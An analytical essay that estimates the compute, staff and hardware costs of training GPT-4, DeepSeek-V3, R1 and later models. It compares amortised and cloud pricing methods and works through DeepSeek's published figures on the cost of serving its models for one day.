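The depreciation rate matters so little because it has two opposite effects. Faster depreciation means that the run uses up a larger share of the hardware's value, but also that less value remains when the run starts. For a chip of a given age, the value lost in the run is greatest when the yearly rate of loss equals one divided by the age. For GPT-4's 1.75-year-old chips, that rate is 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, which gives a maximum loss of $42 million.

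These tests understate the uncertainty in the estimate because they hold the age of the chips fixed. Another test in the study shifted the assumed purchase and start dates, but only by up to about three months, which changed the average cost by between −4% and +10%. If the cluster had been bought new in 2022, the chips would have been 21 months younger and GPT-4's cost would have been 43% higher, even at the lower 2022 price.

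The evidence supports ignoring broken chips, as the study does. The cluster of 384 A100s that trained BLOOM had one or two failures a week. Even if every failure had destroyed a GPU, the average GPU would have lasted at least 3.7 years. Nvidia also repairs or replaces faulty GPUs under warranty.

### Why cloud prices give about twice as much

The cloud method has a single line:

cost of the run = rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours

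DeepSeek used the same approach for its own $5.6 million figure. The hard part is choosing the rental price. For each model, Cottier and colleagues looked for a price from the cloud company its developer most likely used, which was Microsoft for OpenAI, near the date when the developer would have obtained the chips. They normally used the three-year commitment rate, even though the median training time in their data was only about 33 days. Several cloud companies had quoted them prices well below list, and they judged the three-year rate to be closest to what developers actually pay.

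The cloud estimates were about twice as high as the amortised ones on average. Estimates for GPT-3 differ by a similar factor. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the cloud company Lambda suggested that it had cost more than $4.6 million to train. Epoch AI's database gives $2.1 million.

In theory the two methods should agree. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that in a competitive market the hourly rent should match the cost of buying a GPU, after allowing for depreciation and the time value of money. The usual explanation for the gap is that rent includes the cloud company's profit, but the amortised method also leaves out costs that every owner has to pay. Cottier and colleagues state that they exclude interest and the data-centre building, and their formula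 includes no cost for the hours when chips are idle.

The figures for those costs come from Epoch AI's data-centre model, which uses a 7% return on capital and about $1,870 a year per kilowatt of computing equipment for buildings, maintenance, staff and tax. That equipment, including network switches and management machines, needs about 0.93 kilowatts per A100, 14% more than the server alone. The last row assumes the GPUs are in use 70% of the time, as in the earlier examples.

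| Cost | Per A100-hour |
|---|---|
| Value lost by the hardware | $0.64 |
| Electricity | $0.06 |
| 7% return on the hardware's remaining value | $0.14 |
| Buildings, maintenance, staff and tax | $0.20 |
| Idle hours | $0.42 |
| Total | About $1.45 |

The total is twice the 70 cents that the amortised method gives, before the cloud company makes any profit beyond the 7%. The match is partly luck, since the building costs are for a 2026 site and the share of idle hours is a guess. But it suggests that the amortised method underestimates the cost for an owner as well as a tenant.

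Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for frontier models wherever the data allow it, because large developers pay less than public prices and because the result can be broken into components. They are right about the breakdown, but the case for using the method to estimate the total is weaker for OpenAI, which rented its hardware. It trained its models in Microsoft's data centres and, according to Epoch AI, still owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024. Nobody outside the two companies knows what rate it paid. Patel and Wong put GPT-4's training cost at $63 million, or 57 million chip-hours at about $1.10 each. At $1.45 an hour, the run would have cost $83 million.

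### Experiments

A developer uses a lot of compute before and after the final run, on work such as small trial versions, failed attempts and evaluations. Cottier and colleagues account for this by multiplying the final run's compute by a factor. They had four pieces of evidence for the size of this factor.

- OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 used about 14% as much computation as the full model, which gives a multiplier of at least 1.14. Failures and other experiments would raise it.
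- The final run of BLOOM used about 37% of the project's computing, which gives 2.7.
- Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- Across Meta's AI systems, experimentation used about half as much computing as training, which gives 1.5. Training in that figure already includes some tuning and retraining.

From these they chose a range of 1.2 to 4, with a 90% chance of containing the true multiplier. They used a log-normal distribution, which is symmetric in ratios, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends, √(1.2 × 4), or 2.2. For GPT-4, multiplying $40 million by 2.2 gives $88 million, and the ends of the range give $48 million and $160 million. The study's own figure for the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 is $90 million.

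Newer evidence points to larger multipliers. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu, et al., 2026) uses the training logs of Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model that the French lab Kyutai built over nine months. Excluding the language model that Moshi builds on, final runs used less than 4% of the compute, design work and tuning 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and safety analyses and comparison experiments for the published paper 11%. Total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for the language model, which had a fairly standard design, and about 40 times for the main speech model, which had a new one.

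Moshi is a poor guide to GPT-4 in that a laboratory can repeat a small final run dozens of times, but no company in 2022 could have run dozens of experiments with 25,000 GPUs for three months each. López-Rauhut and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other models. Still, the difference between 6.5 and 40 within one project suggests that the multiplier depends on how new the design is, which a single range for all models can't capture.

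OpenAI's later spending also exceeds the range. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, based on reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors. For the final run of GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give about $390 million, so the 2024 total was around 13 times the cost of this run. Counting the final runs of other released models would lower the ratio, and some of the $5 billion went to models that came out later or never. Even so, a multiplier of 2.2 looks too low for a company developing several models at once.

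OpenAI's reported $3 billion of training spending must include many runs besides the final ones, because it is far more than the final runs of its released models could have cost. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* relies on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training. Reading "training" as only the final runs would wrongly give a multiplier of only 1.33.

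### Staff

The development method also includes the cost of researchers, engineers and managers. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the number of people credited on each paper by the share of their time they spent on the model, their yearly pay and the length of the project. They assumed a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the model (range 5% to 80%) and cost the company $330,000 a year (range $210,000 to $690,000). Equity accounts for most of the range in pay.

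OpenAI credited 284 people on GPT-4. At the median values, they are equivalent to 57 full-time staff, who cost $19 million a year. The final estimate is higher because development took more than a year and the mean of these skewed ranges is above the median.

Across the four models, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost, hardware 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to between 19% and 33%. Gemini Ultra, which the study treats as unusual, had the highest staff share, partly because Google's own chips were cheap and partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

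If GPT-4's $90 million of hardware was between 47% and 64% of its development cost, the whole project cost $140 million to $190 million. The lower end is more likely, because the 47% comes from Gemini Ultra, where staff made up an unusually high share of the cost. These numbers are rough because counting names on a paper is a weak way to measure labor, and the stock of a start-up like OpenAI was hard to value in 2022.

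### Different figures for different questions

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given the only official indication of GPT-4's cost. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that someone at an MIT event asked whether training had cost $100 million, and Altman replied that it was more than that. He didn't elaborate. The figure might cover the whole development project, or only the price OpenAI paid Microsoft for the final run and the experiments. Either would be consistent with an amortised cost of $40 million for the final run alone.

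A much higher estimate, published in 2023, put the cost of GPT-4 at about half a billion dollars. It includes the purchase of the entire cluster, plus up to a year of salaries and electricity. Leaked projections for 2022 support this estimate, showing that OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff, a total of $505 million. Pricing the hardware directly also supports it. At $15,000 each, 25,000 GPUs cost $375 million, and if GPUs are 70% of the cost of a cluster, the whole cluster costs $536 million.

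That cluster price and the $766 million in the amortised calculation are based on the same chips at the same price. They differ only in the cost of everything around the GPUs, which is 30% of the cluster's cost in one and 51% in the other.

The argument for counting the whole purchase is that nobody could rent 25,000 top GPUs for just three months in 2022. Cloud companies wanted commitments that covered most of a chip's useful life, so a developer had to be willing to risk the full sum. The argument against is that the chips could still train other models and serve customers after August 2022, and a company that charged their full price to GPT-4 would have to treat them as free from then on. The full price is therefore the better estimate of how much money a developer had to risk, and a share of it is the better estimate of how much of the chips' value GPT-4 used.

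| Question | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| How much value did the final run use up? | $40 million |
| What would the final run have cost to rent? | $63 million to $83 million |
| What did all the computing for its development cost? | About $90 million |
| What did development cost, including staff? | $140 million to $190 million |
| What did the cluster cost to buy? | $540 million to $800 million |

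The choice of row matters for policy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a policy proposal, takes its $41 million figure for GPT-4's training run from Epoch AI's database but estimates the cost of the cluster separately for each generation of models. This is the right approach for a government asking who could afford to build a frontier model, because the cluster is the larger obstacle.

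Based on SemiAnalysis's numbers, an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. At 40% of that peak, repeating GPT-4's training run today would take 15 million H100-hours. That would cost $21 million for an owner paying $1.42 an hour, or $41 million for someone renting at the October 2026 market rate of $2.74. The run would also finish much sooner. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month.

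### How uncertain the $40 million is

Cottier and colleagues estimated the error in their method with a simulation like the one Epoch AI later ran for the B200. For models trained on GPUs, they give a 90% chance that the true amortised cost is between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate, which is $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The purchase price of the hardware is less uncertain, at 0.5 to 2 times the estimate. Models trained on Google's chips have the widest range, 0.2 to 5 times, because nobody outside Google knows what the chips cost. For Gemini Ultra, estimated at $30 million, the range is $6 million to $150 million.

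Two inputs produce nearly all of the GPU range. The study considers its chip prices accurate to within a factor of 2 and its chip-hours to within a factor of 3. If the two errors are independent and log-normal, they combine as

exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) = 3.7

which is almost the whole of the stated range. The other inputs, such as the electricity price and the depreciation rate, hardly matter by comparison.

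GPT-4's chip-hours may be better known than those of most models. SemiAnalysis's reports imply between 43 million (20,000 chips for 90 days) and 60 million (25,000 chips for 100 days). If that range is right, the chip price is the main remaining uncertainty, and the amortised cost is known to within about a factor of two either way, or $20 million to $80 million. However, both chip counts come from the same firm, whose sources are anonymous, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct.

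The simulated range covers errors in the inputs but not the choice of which costs to include. The study left out the building, for example, and leaving out the servers too would not have widened the range. AI companies' own statements are hardly more precise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train.

### Checks against BLOOM and OPT-175B

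Few developers have published both how much compute a model used and what it cost. Cottier and colleagues found two cases they could compare with their estimates.

| | Amortised method | Cloud method | Cost from the developers' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | $0.8 to $0.9 million | $2.0 million | About $1.2 million |
| OPT-175B | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $1.98 million |

BLOOM's final run took 1.16 million A100-hours, so the amortised estimate works out to 70 to 80 cents an hour, close to the rate in the GPT-4 calculation. The reported cost is less direct than the table suggests, because the grant of about €3 million covered the whole project, including experiments. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so its share of the grant would be about $1.2 million if spending was divided among activities in the same proportions as energy. The model's web page puts the whole project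 at the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing. At 37%, the final run would account for $0.7 million to $1.9 million, which fits the amortised estimate and comes close to the cloud one.

According to Meta's training logbook, OPT-175B cost $2,500 an hour to train, and the run lasted 793.5 hours. Compared with that cost, the amortised estimate is 65% too low and the cloud estimate 25% too low. The study suggests that either the cluster cost more per hour than its number of GPUs implies or the logbook's figure is only approximate. A round number like $2,500 could easily be a quick estimate. Even so, the low cloud estimate doesn't fit the study's expectation that cloud prices overstate what large developers pay, since Meta is one of the largest.

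The amortised method underestimated the cost both times, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, as expected of a method that omits interest, buildings and idle time. Raising GPT-4's $40 million by the same factors gives $53 million to $113 million for the final run. This correction is a large extrapolation, because GPT-4 used about 50 times as many chip-hours as BLOOM. A buyer of 25,000 GPUs can negotiate better prices than a buyer of a few hundred, but a larger cluster also needs an extra layer of network switches.

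## DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek published the chip count for V3, which it released in December 2024, whereas the count for GPT-4 came from a leak. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) splits the training into three stages and prices each at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
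| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them and needed 3.7 days per trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 54 days.

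DeepSeek said that the total leaves out the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see whether it matters. With the multiplier of 1.2 to 4 from the GPT-4 estimates, all the computing for V3 would cost $6.7 million to $22 million. The $5.6 million also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the cluster. At SemiAnalysis's all-in price of $31,250 per H100, 2,048 GPUs would cost $64 million.

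### Other prices for the same hours

The amortised method used for GPT-4 gives a lower cost than DeepSeek's $5.6 million. V3's knowledge ends in July 2024, so DeepSeek probably trained it in the second half of that year, when the H800 had been available for roughly 15 months. By then, a $31,250 chip would have been worth about $20,900. The run used 318 chip-years, which would have reduced the hardware's value by $2.1 million, and electricity adds about $0.2 million.

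| Basis for the price | Per GPU-hour | Cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and electricity | $0.86 | $2.4 million |
| SemiAnalysis's 2025 cost for an H100 owner | $1.42 | $4.0 million |
| DeepSeek's assumption | $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| RunPod's on-demand H100 prices, April 2026 | $2.49 to $2.69 | $6.9 to $7.5 million |
| Neocloud transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $7.6 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $9.8 million |

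The RunPod cloud prices come from *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which used them to estimate the cost of other training runs. Every row is within a factor of 2.4 of DeepSeek's figure. Even Amazon's 2025 list price of $6.88 per GPU-hour gives only $19 million. If Chinese buyers had paid twice as much for the hardware, the amortised cost would be only $4.5 million.

Estimated by the same method, training cost $2.4 million for V3 and $40 million for GPT-4. V3 needed about 6.5 times fewer calculations, and newer chips account for most of the remaining difference.

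### Are the GPU-hours believable?

The price per GPU-hour is known to within a factor of about two, so the cost estimate depends on whether the figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours is right. Outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's logs, but they can estimate how much computation the training needed and check whether the chips could have done it in that many GPU-hours.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* does this for pre-training. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only some of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token:

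6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 calculations

Dividing DeepSeek-V3's training compute by the 2.664 million GPU-hours gives 343 trillion calculations a second per chip. Epoch AI put utilization at 23% of the H800's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the training.

This figure looks low because it is measured against the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak used for most utilization figures. Against the 16-bit peak, the same speed is 46% utilization for the slower version of the H800, which Epoch AI assumed, and about 35% for the faster version. Both are close to GPT-4's estimated range of 34% to 42%.

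If DeepSeek had used twice the hours for the same tokens, its chips would have worked at half this speed. Epoch AI thought the reported hours were, if anything, high, and attributed this to the difficulty of training a mixture-of-experts model across many chips. Each token has to reach eight active experts in each of 58 layers, and most of those experts are on other GPUs. Sending the data once in one direction over the cluster's ordinary network would take about 11 days. The full exchange needs several such transfers, so it could have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek avoided this by communicating and calculating at the same time and by making tokens more likely to use experts on nearby chips.

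*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, within about 10% of the reported total. It uses a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens, rather than taking the number from DeepSeek. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour.

The check is incomplete because outsiders can count the parameters in the published model but not the tokens used to train it. If the true token count were twice the reported figure and the chips ran at the same speed, the run would have cost about $11 million.

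### The dispute of early 2025

DeepSeek released R1, which reasons through a problem step by step before answering, on January 20, 2025. That month, investors around the world sold technology shares because they feared that cheap models threatened companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* attributed the sell-off to the training-cost figure. DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier, for V3 rather than R1.

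On January 31, 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. It thought DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared these with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research, and training and running models. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* reported the server estimate as $1.3 billion.

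The $1.6 billion and $5.6 million figures are compatible, though many headlines treat them as contradictory. DeepSeek's 50,000 GPUs can supply 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's training used 0.6% of that. As with GPT-4, the price of the cluster that trained the model, here about $64 million, is a better guide to who could have attempted the run, while the $5.6 million better reflects how efficiently DeepSeek trains.

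Efficiency comparisons should also use the cost of other companies' final training runs. Patel and colleagues put the training of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, several times V3's cost. They did not find the gap surprising because they estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about four each year. Epoch AI similarly wrote that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing as V3 and performed worse because it lacked V3's newer design features.

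### Which criticisms hold up

The strongest criticism is that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the full cost of developing V3. DeepSeek had said this itself, but much of the coverage missed it. Patel and colleagues pointed out that a whole team spent several months on just one design improvement, which reduces the memory needed to run a model. They counted about 150 employees at DeepSeek. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues used for OpenAI's staff, they would cost about $50 million a year, or nine times as much as the final run. Chinese pay may be lower on average, although Patel and colleagues reported offers above $1.3 million.

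Critics also complained that the $5.6 million figure leaves out the total cost of owning the hardware. They are right about the hours when the GPUs were idle and about the rest of the fleet, but not about the hours V3 used, because a rental price already covers the owner's costs.

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it did not pay the $2 rate, but SemiAnalysis's estimates suggest that the rate was fair. The $1.6 billion and the $944 million add up to $2.54 billion, or $1.45 per GPU-hour if they cover four years of constant use by 50,000 GPUs. At 70% use, the cost is $2.07. Over three years instead of the assumed four, it would be $1.94 at constant use and $2.77 at 70%. The fleet probably also includes cheaper chips than the H800. Still, these estimates don't suggest that $2 was far too low, and in October 2024 some resellers were renting out H100s for less.

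Critics who suspected DeepSeek of hiding GPU-hours have the weakest case. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting, and the arithmetic supports that.

Some of the work behind V3 was paid for outside its training run. DeepSeek used its R1 series to teach V3 reasoning, and the 5,000 GPU hours of post-training can't include the cost of developing those models. Patel and colleagues also believed that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI bore part of the cost of V3's performance, which a component model of DeepSeek's run would not include.

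### The $294,000 figure for R1

Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek hadn't said how much computing R1 took, and suspected that it kept the figure private because it would reveal how many GPUs the company owned. DeepSeek disclosed the figure in September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The supplementary material gives a cost of $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the breakdown.

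| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The figure covers only the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1. Most of that training was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly adds this figure to the cost of the base model, which it gives as roughly $6 million. Using $5.6 million for the base model, the total is about $5.9 million. The table leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which used A100 GPUs.

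The disclosure doesn't support SemiAnalysis's suspicion, because R1 took only 5% as many GPU-hours as V3. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a similar amount for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, which took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $530,000.

Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million for R1 was more than three times too high. The largest unknown was how many answers the model wrote in each training step. Epoch AI assumed 65,536, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, but the preprint gives 512 for a trial with a smaller model. If R1-Zero used the same setting, it wrote 1/128 as much text as Epoch AI assumed, and the GPUs achieved only about 1% of their peak instead of 23%. Epoch AI's very large overestimates of text volume and GPU efficiency would then have mostly cancelled out. A method that works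 well for pre-training can therefore fail badly for reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time writing answers one token at a time.

### What developers have disclosed since

To check another pre-training run the way Epoch AI checked V3's, you need its active parameter count, training token count and GPU-hours. Few developers of open-weight models publish all three.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
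|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 5 billion | Not given | 2.1 million |
| Apertus-70B (2025) | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | About 6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | Not given |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | Not given | Not given |

The rows for gpt-oss and Apertus come from *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Apertus, a Swiss public-sector model, is the only newer model in the table that passes the full test. Its GPUs each averaged about 290 trillion calculations a second, 15% fewer than DeepSeek's, which is further evidence that V3's GPU-hours were ordinary. At $2 per GPU-hour, training Apertus would have cost about $12 million, though it was never close to the frontier.

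OpenAI's GPU-hours for gpt-oss are harder to interpret. At V3's speed per GPU, 2.1 million hours could train a model with 5 billion active parameters on about 86 trillion tokens, far more than the other models were trained on. Either the chips worked much less efficiently on such a small active model, or much of the time was spent on something other than pre-training, such as reinforcement learning.

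DeepSeek itself has become less open. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of both new models and the number of training tokens, but its introduction and pre-training chapter include neither GPU-hours nor cost. At V3's speed per GPU, V4-Pro would have needed about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The smaller V4-Flash has only 13 billion active parameters and would have needed 2.0 million GPU-hours, or $4 million, less than V3 even though it was trained on twice as much text.

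DeepSeek did not publish this cost, and these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. DeepSeek changed how the model processes long texts, which should reduce the computation. But V4's training was less stable than V3's, which never had to go back to an earlier saved version. When V4's training became unstable, DeepSeek returned to a slightly earlier version and switched to a safer method that takes about 20% longer, though it described the overall delay as negligible. Post-training probably costs more too, because DeepSeek now trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, before combining them.

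Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is larger still. Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips, the number of tokens, or the GPU-hours, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, and its chips ran at V3's speed, pre-training took about 17 million GPU-hours and cost $33 million at $2 an hour. If it was trained on only as many as V3, the cost was $15 million. The explainer suggests that Moonshot has thousands of chips of the H100's generation. With 5,000 of them, the $33 million run would have taken about four and a half months, which is slow but possible.

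In October, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the best open-weight model once Moonshot released its weights. A training cost for K3.1 Pro alone would leave out the much larger run that produced K3, just as the $294,000 figure for R1 leaves out the training of V3.

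## The cost of serving a model, from DeepSeek's published day

A developer pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. The usual measure is the cost per million tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the hardware / millions of tokens processed per hour

If an eight-GPU server rents for $16 an hour and generates 14,800 tokens a second, it produces 53.3 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.30. The hourly cost is calculated the same way as in the training estimates, but the number of tokens is harder to estimate because a server running the same model can generate anywhere from a few hundred to more than 20,000 tokens a second. The rate depends on how many requests the server handles at once, how quickly it responds to each one and how long the prompts are.

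### What sets the number of tokens

In each request, the user sends input tokens and the model writes output tokens. The model can read the whole input in parallel, a phase called prefill, which keeps the processors busy. It then writes the output one token at a time, a phase called decoding, and the GPUs have to load the model's parameters from memory again for every token. The processors spend much of that time waiting, so an output token usually costs more than an input token.

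Operators reduce the waiting by batching, or handling many conversations together. Once a GPU has loaded the parameters, it can use them for the next token of every conversation in the batch. But a bigger batch takes longer, so each user's reply arrives more slowly. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, compare a small batch to a race car and a large one to a city bus, which is slower but splits the cost among many passengers.

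Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that different tokens need different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters. A formula from Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, shows how quickly this happens. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so for a batch of b conversations,

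share of experts in use = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^b

The share of experts in use is 3% for one conversation, 64% for 32 and over 99% for 200. A GPU cluster loads 37 billion parameters per token when it serves one person, but only about 3.4 billion when it serves 200, because the 200 conversations share nearly all the parameters it loads. The formula assumes that every expert is equally likely to be chosen. Patel and colleagues measured 50% to 60% at a batch of 32, a little below the formula's 64%, which suggests that some experts are chosen more often than others.

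As the model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache and uses them for every later token. If a new request begins with text the model has already processed, such as the earlier turns of the same conversation, the operator can reuse the stored results and skip most of the prefill.

### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

DeepSeek published figures on serving V3 and R1 over the 24 hours ending at noon Beijing time on February 28, 2025. They cover all requests from its website, app and paid API. Few AI companies have released anything comparable, and readers can check nearly every figure against the others.

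DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 GPUs each, and assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, as it had for training. Its users sent 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were already in the cache, and the models generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek calculated revenue as if every token were billed at R1's prices.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 226.75 × 8 × 24 | 43,536 |
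| Cost of the day | 43,536 × $2 | $87,072 |
| Cost per million output tokens | $87,072 / 168,000 | $0.52 |
| Revenue from cached input | 342,000 million × $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Revenue from other input | 266,000 million × $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Revenue from output | 168,000 million × $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total revenue | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own revenue figure is $562,027, and rounding in the token counts explains the $73 difference. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955. That profit is 545% of the cost, which is DeepSeek's well-known margin, and 84.5% of revenue, which is the gross margin.

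The server count also agrees with DeepSeek's reported speeds. DeepSeek runs prefill and decoding on separate servers, and reported that a prefill server averaged 73,700 input tokens a second and a decoding server 14,800 output tokens a second. At those speeds, the day's input would have needed 95.5 servers and its output 131.4, a total of 226.9. DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the same totals, however, so the agreement might not independently confirm the count.

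Better evidence comes from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which describes an outside, open-source replication of the system on 96 H100s. The replication processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second per server. Its output speed was 51% higher than DeepSeek's, but the test used uniform inputs of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's models generated each token from an average context of 4,989 tokens. DeepSeek's speeds are therefore quite believable for a company with enough users to fill the batches.

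The $0.52 figure is the whole bill divided by output tokens alone. Splitting the bill by server type gives $0.30 per million output tokens and $0.14 per million uncached input tokens, if cached input costs nothing. LMSYS's figure of $0.20 per million output tokens also covers only the output servers, since it equals $16 an hour divided by output speed. LMSYS was therefore 1.5 times cheaper, not the 2.6 times that a comparison with the $0.52 would suggest.

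DeepSeek's batches were very large. Each reply arrived at 20 to 22 tokens a second, and the servers together generated 1.9 million tokens a second, so the system was generating about 93,000 replies at any moment, or about 88 for each GPU assigned to decoding.

### Why the real revenue was lower

DeepSeek called the revenue theoretical and wrote that the actual figure was "substantially lower" because V3 costs customers much less than R1, the website and app are free, and DeepSeek gives an automatic discount at night. Much of the reporting led with the 545% margin, though ThePrint and *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) covered the caveats.

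DeepSeek didn't say how much of its traffic came from paying customers, so outsiders can't calculate its real margin. Its costs were 15.5% of the theoretical revenue, so it broke even if it collected that share. LMSYS described its own $0.20 per million output tokens as about a fifth of DeepSeek's chat price, which implies that V3's output was priced at about $1 per million tokens, less than half of R1's price. If the average price was half of R1's, DeepSeek needed payment for about 31% of its traffic to break even. If customers paid for only a quarter of the traffic at that average price, DeepSeek collected about $70,000 and lost money that day.

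DeepSeek's reported cost is also lower because it had other work for its servers. At busy times it used up to 278 servers for inference, and at night it moved some of them to research and training. A company with no other use for them would have paid for all 278 all day, at a cost of $106,752, or $0.64 per million output tokens.

DeepSeek also saved money by giving customers a slower service. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* found that in May 2025 Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much as DeepSeek to serve R1 but responded 25 seconds sooner. DeepSeek limited the context to 64,000 tokens, one of the smallest limits among major providers. Its costs really were low, but for a service that many customers would consider worse.

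### Which inputs move the cost

The next table changes one condition of DeepSeek's day at a time. Traffic means the number of tokens users request, and the servers stay the same unless noted. The cache rows use speeds per GPU of 4,026 uncached input tokens and 1,850 output tokens a second, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) derives from DeepSeek's figures. These rows again treat cached input as free.

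| Condition | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the traffic | $5.18 |
| Replies at 116 tokens a second, on Erdil's estimate | $1.32 |
| Half the traffic | $1.04 |
| $3.53 per GPU-hour, the median advertised H100 price in October 2026 | $0.91 |
| No cache hits | $0.80 |
| $2.74 per GPU-hour, the neocloud price in October 2026 | $0.71 |
| 278 servers all day | $0.64 |
| DeepSeek's day as reported | $0.52 |
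| $1.42 per GPU-hour, SemiAnalysis's cost for an H100 owner | $0.37 |
| 95% cache hits | $0.33 |

Load has the largest effect because there is no natural limit to how much low traffic can raise the cost. Halving the traffic doubles the cost, as does doubling the rent, but rents seldom rise tenfold, while a new service can easily have a tenth of the users it planned for. Reply speed has the next largest effect, and the cache matters least for this workload, where each ten-point fall in the hit rate adds about 10% to the cost.

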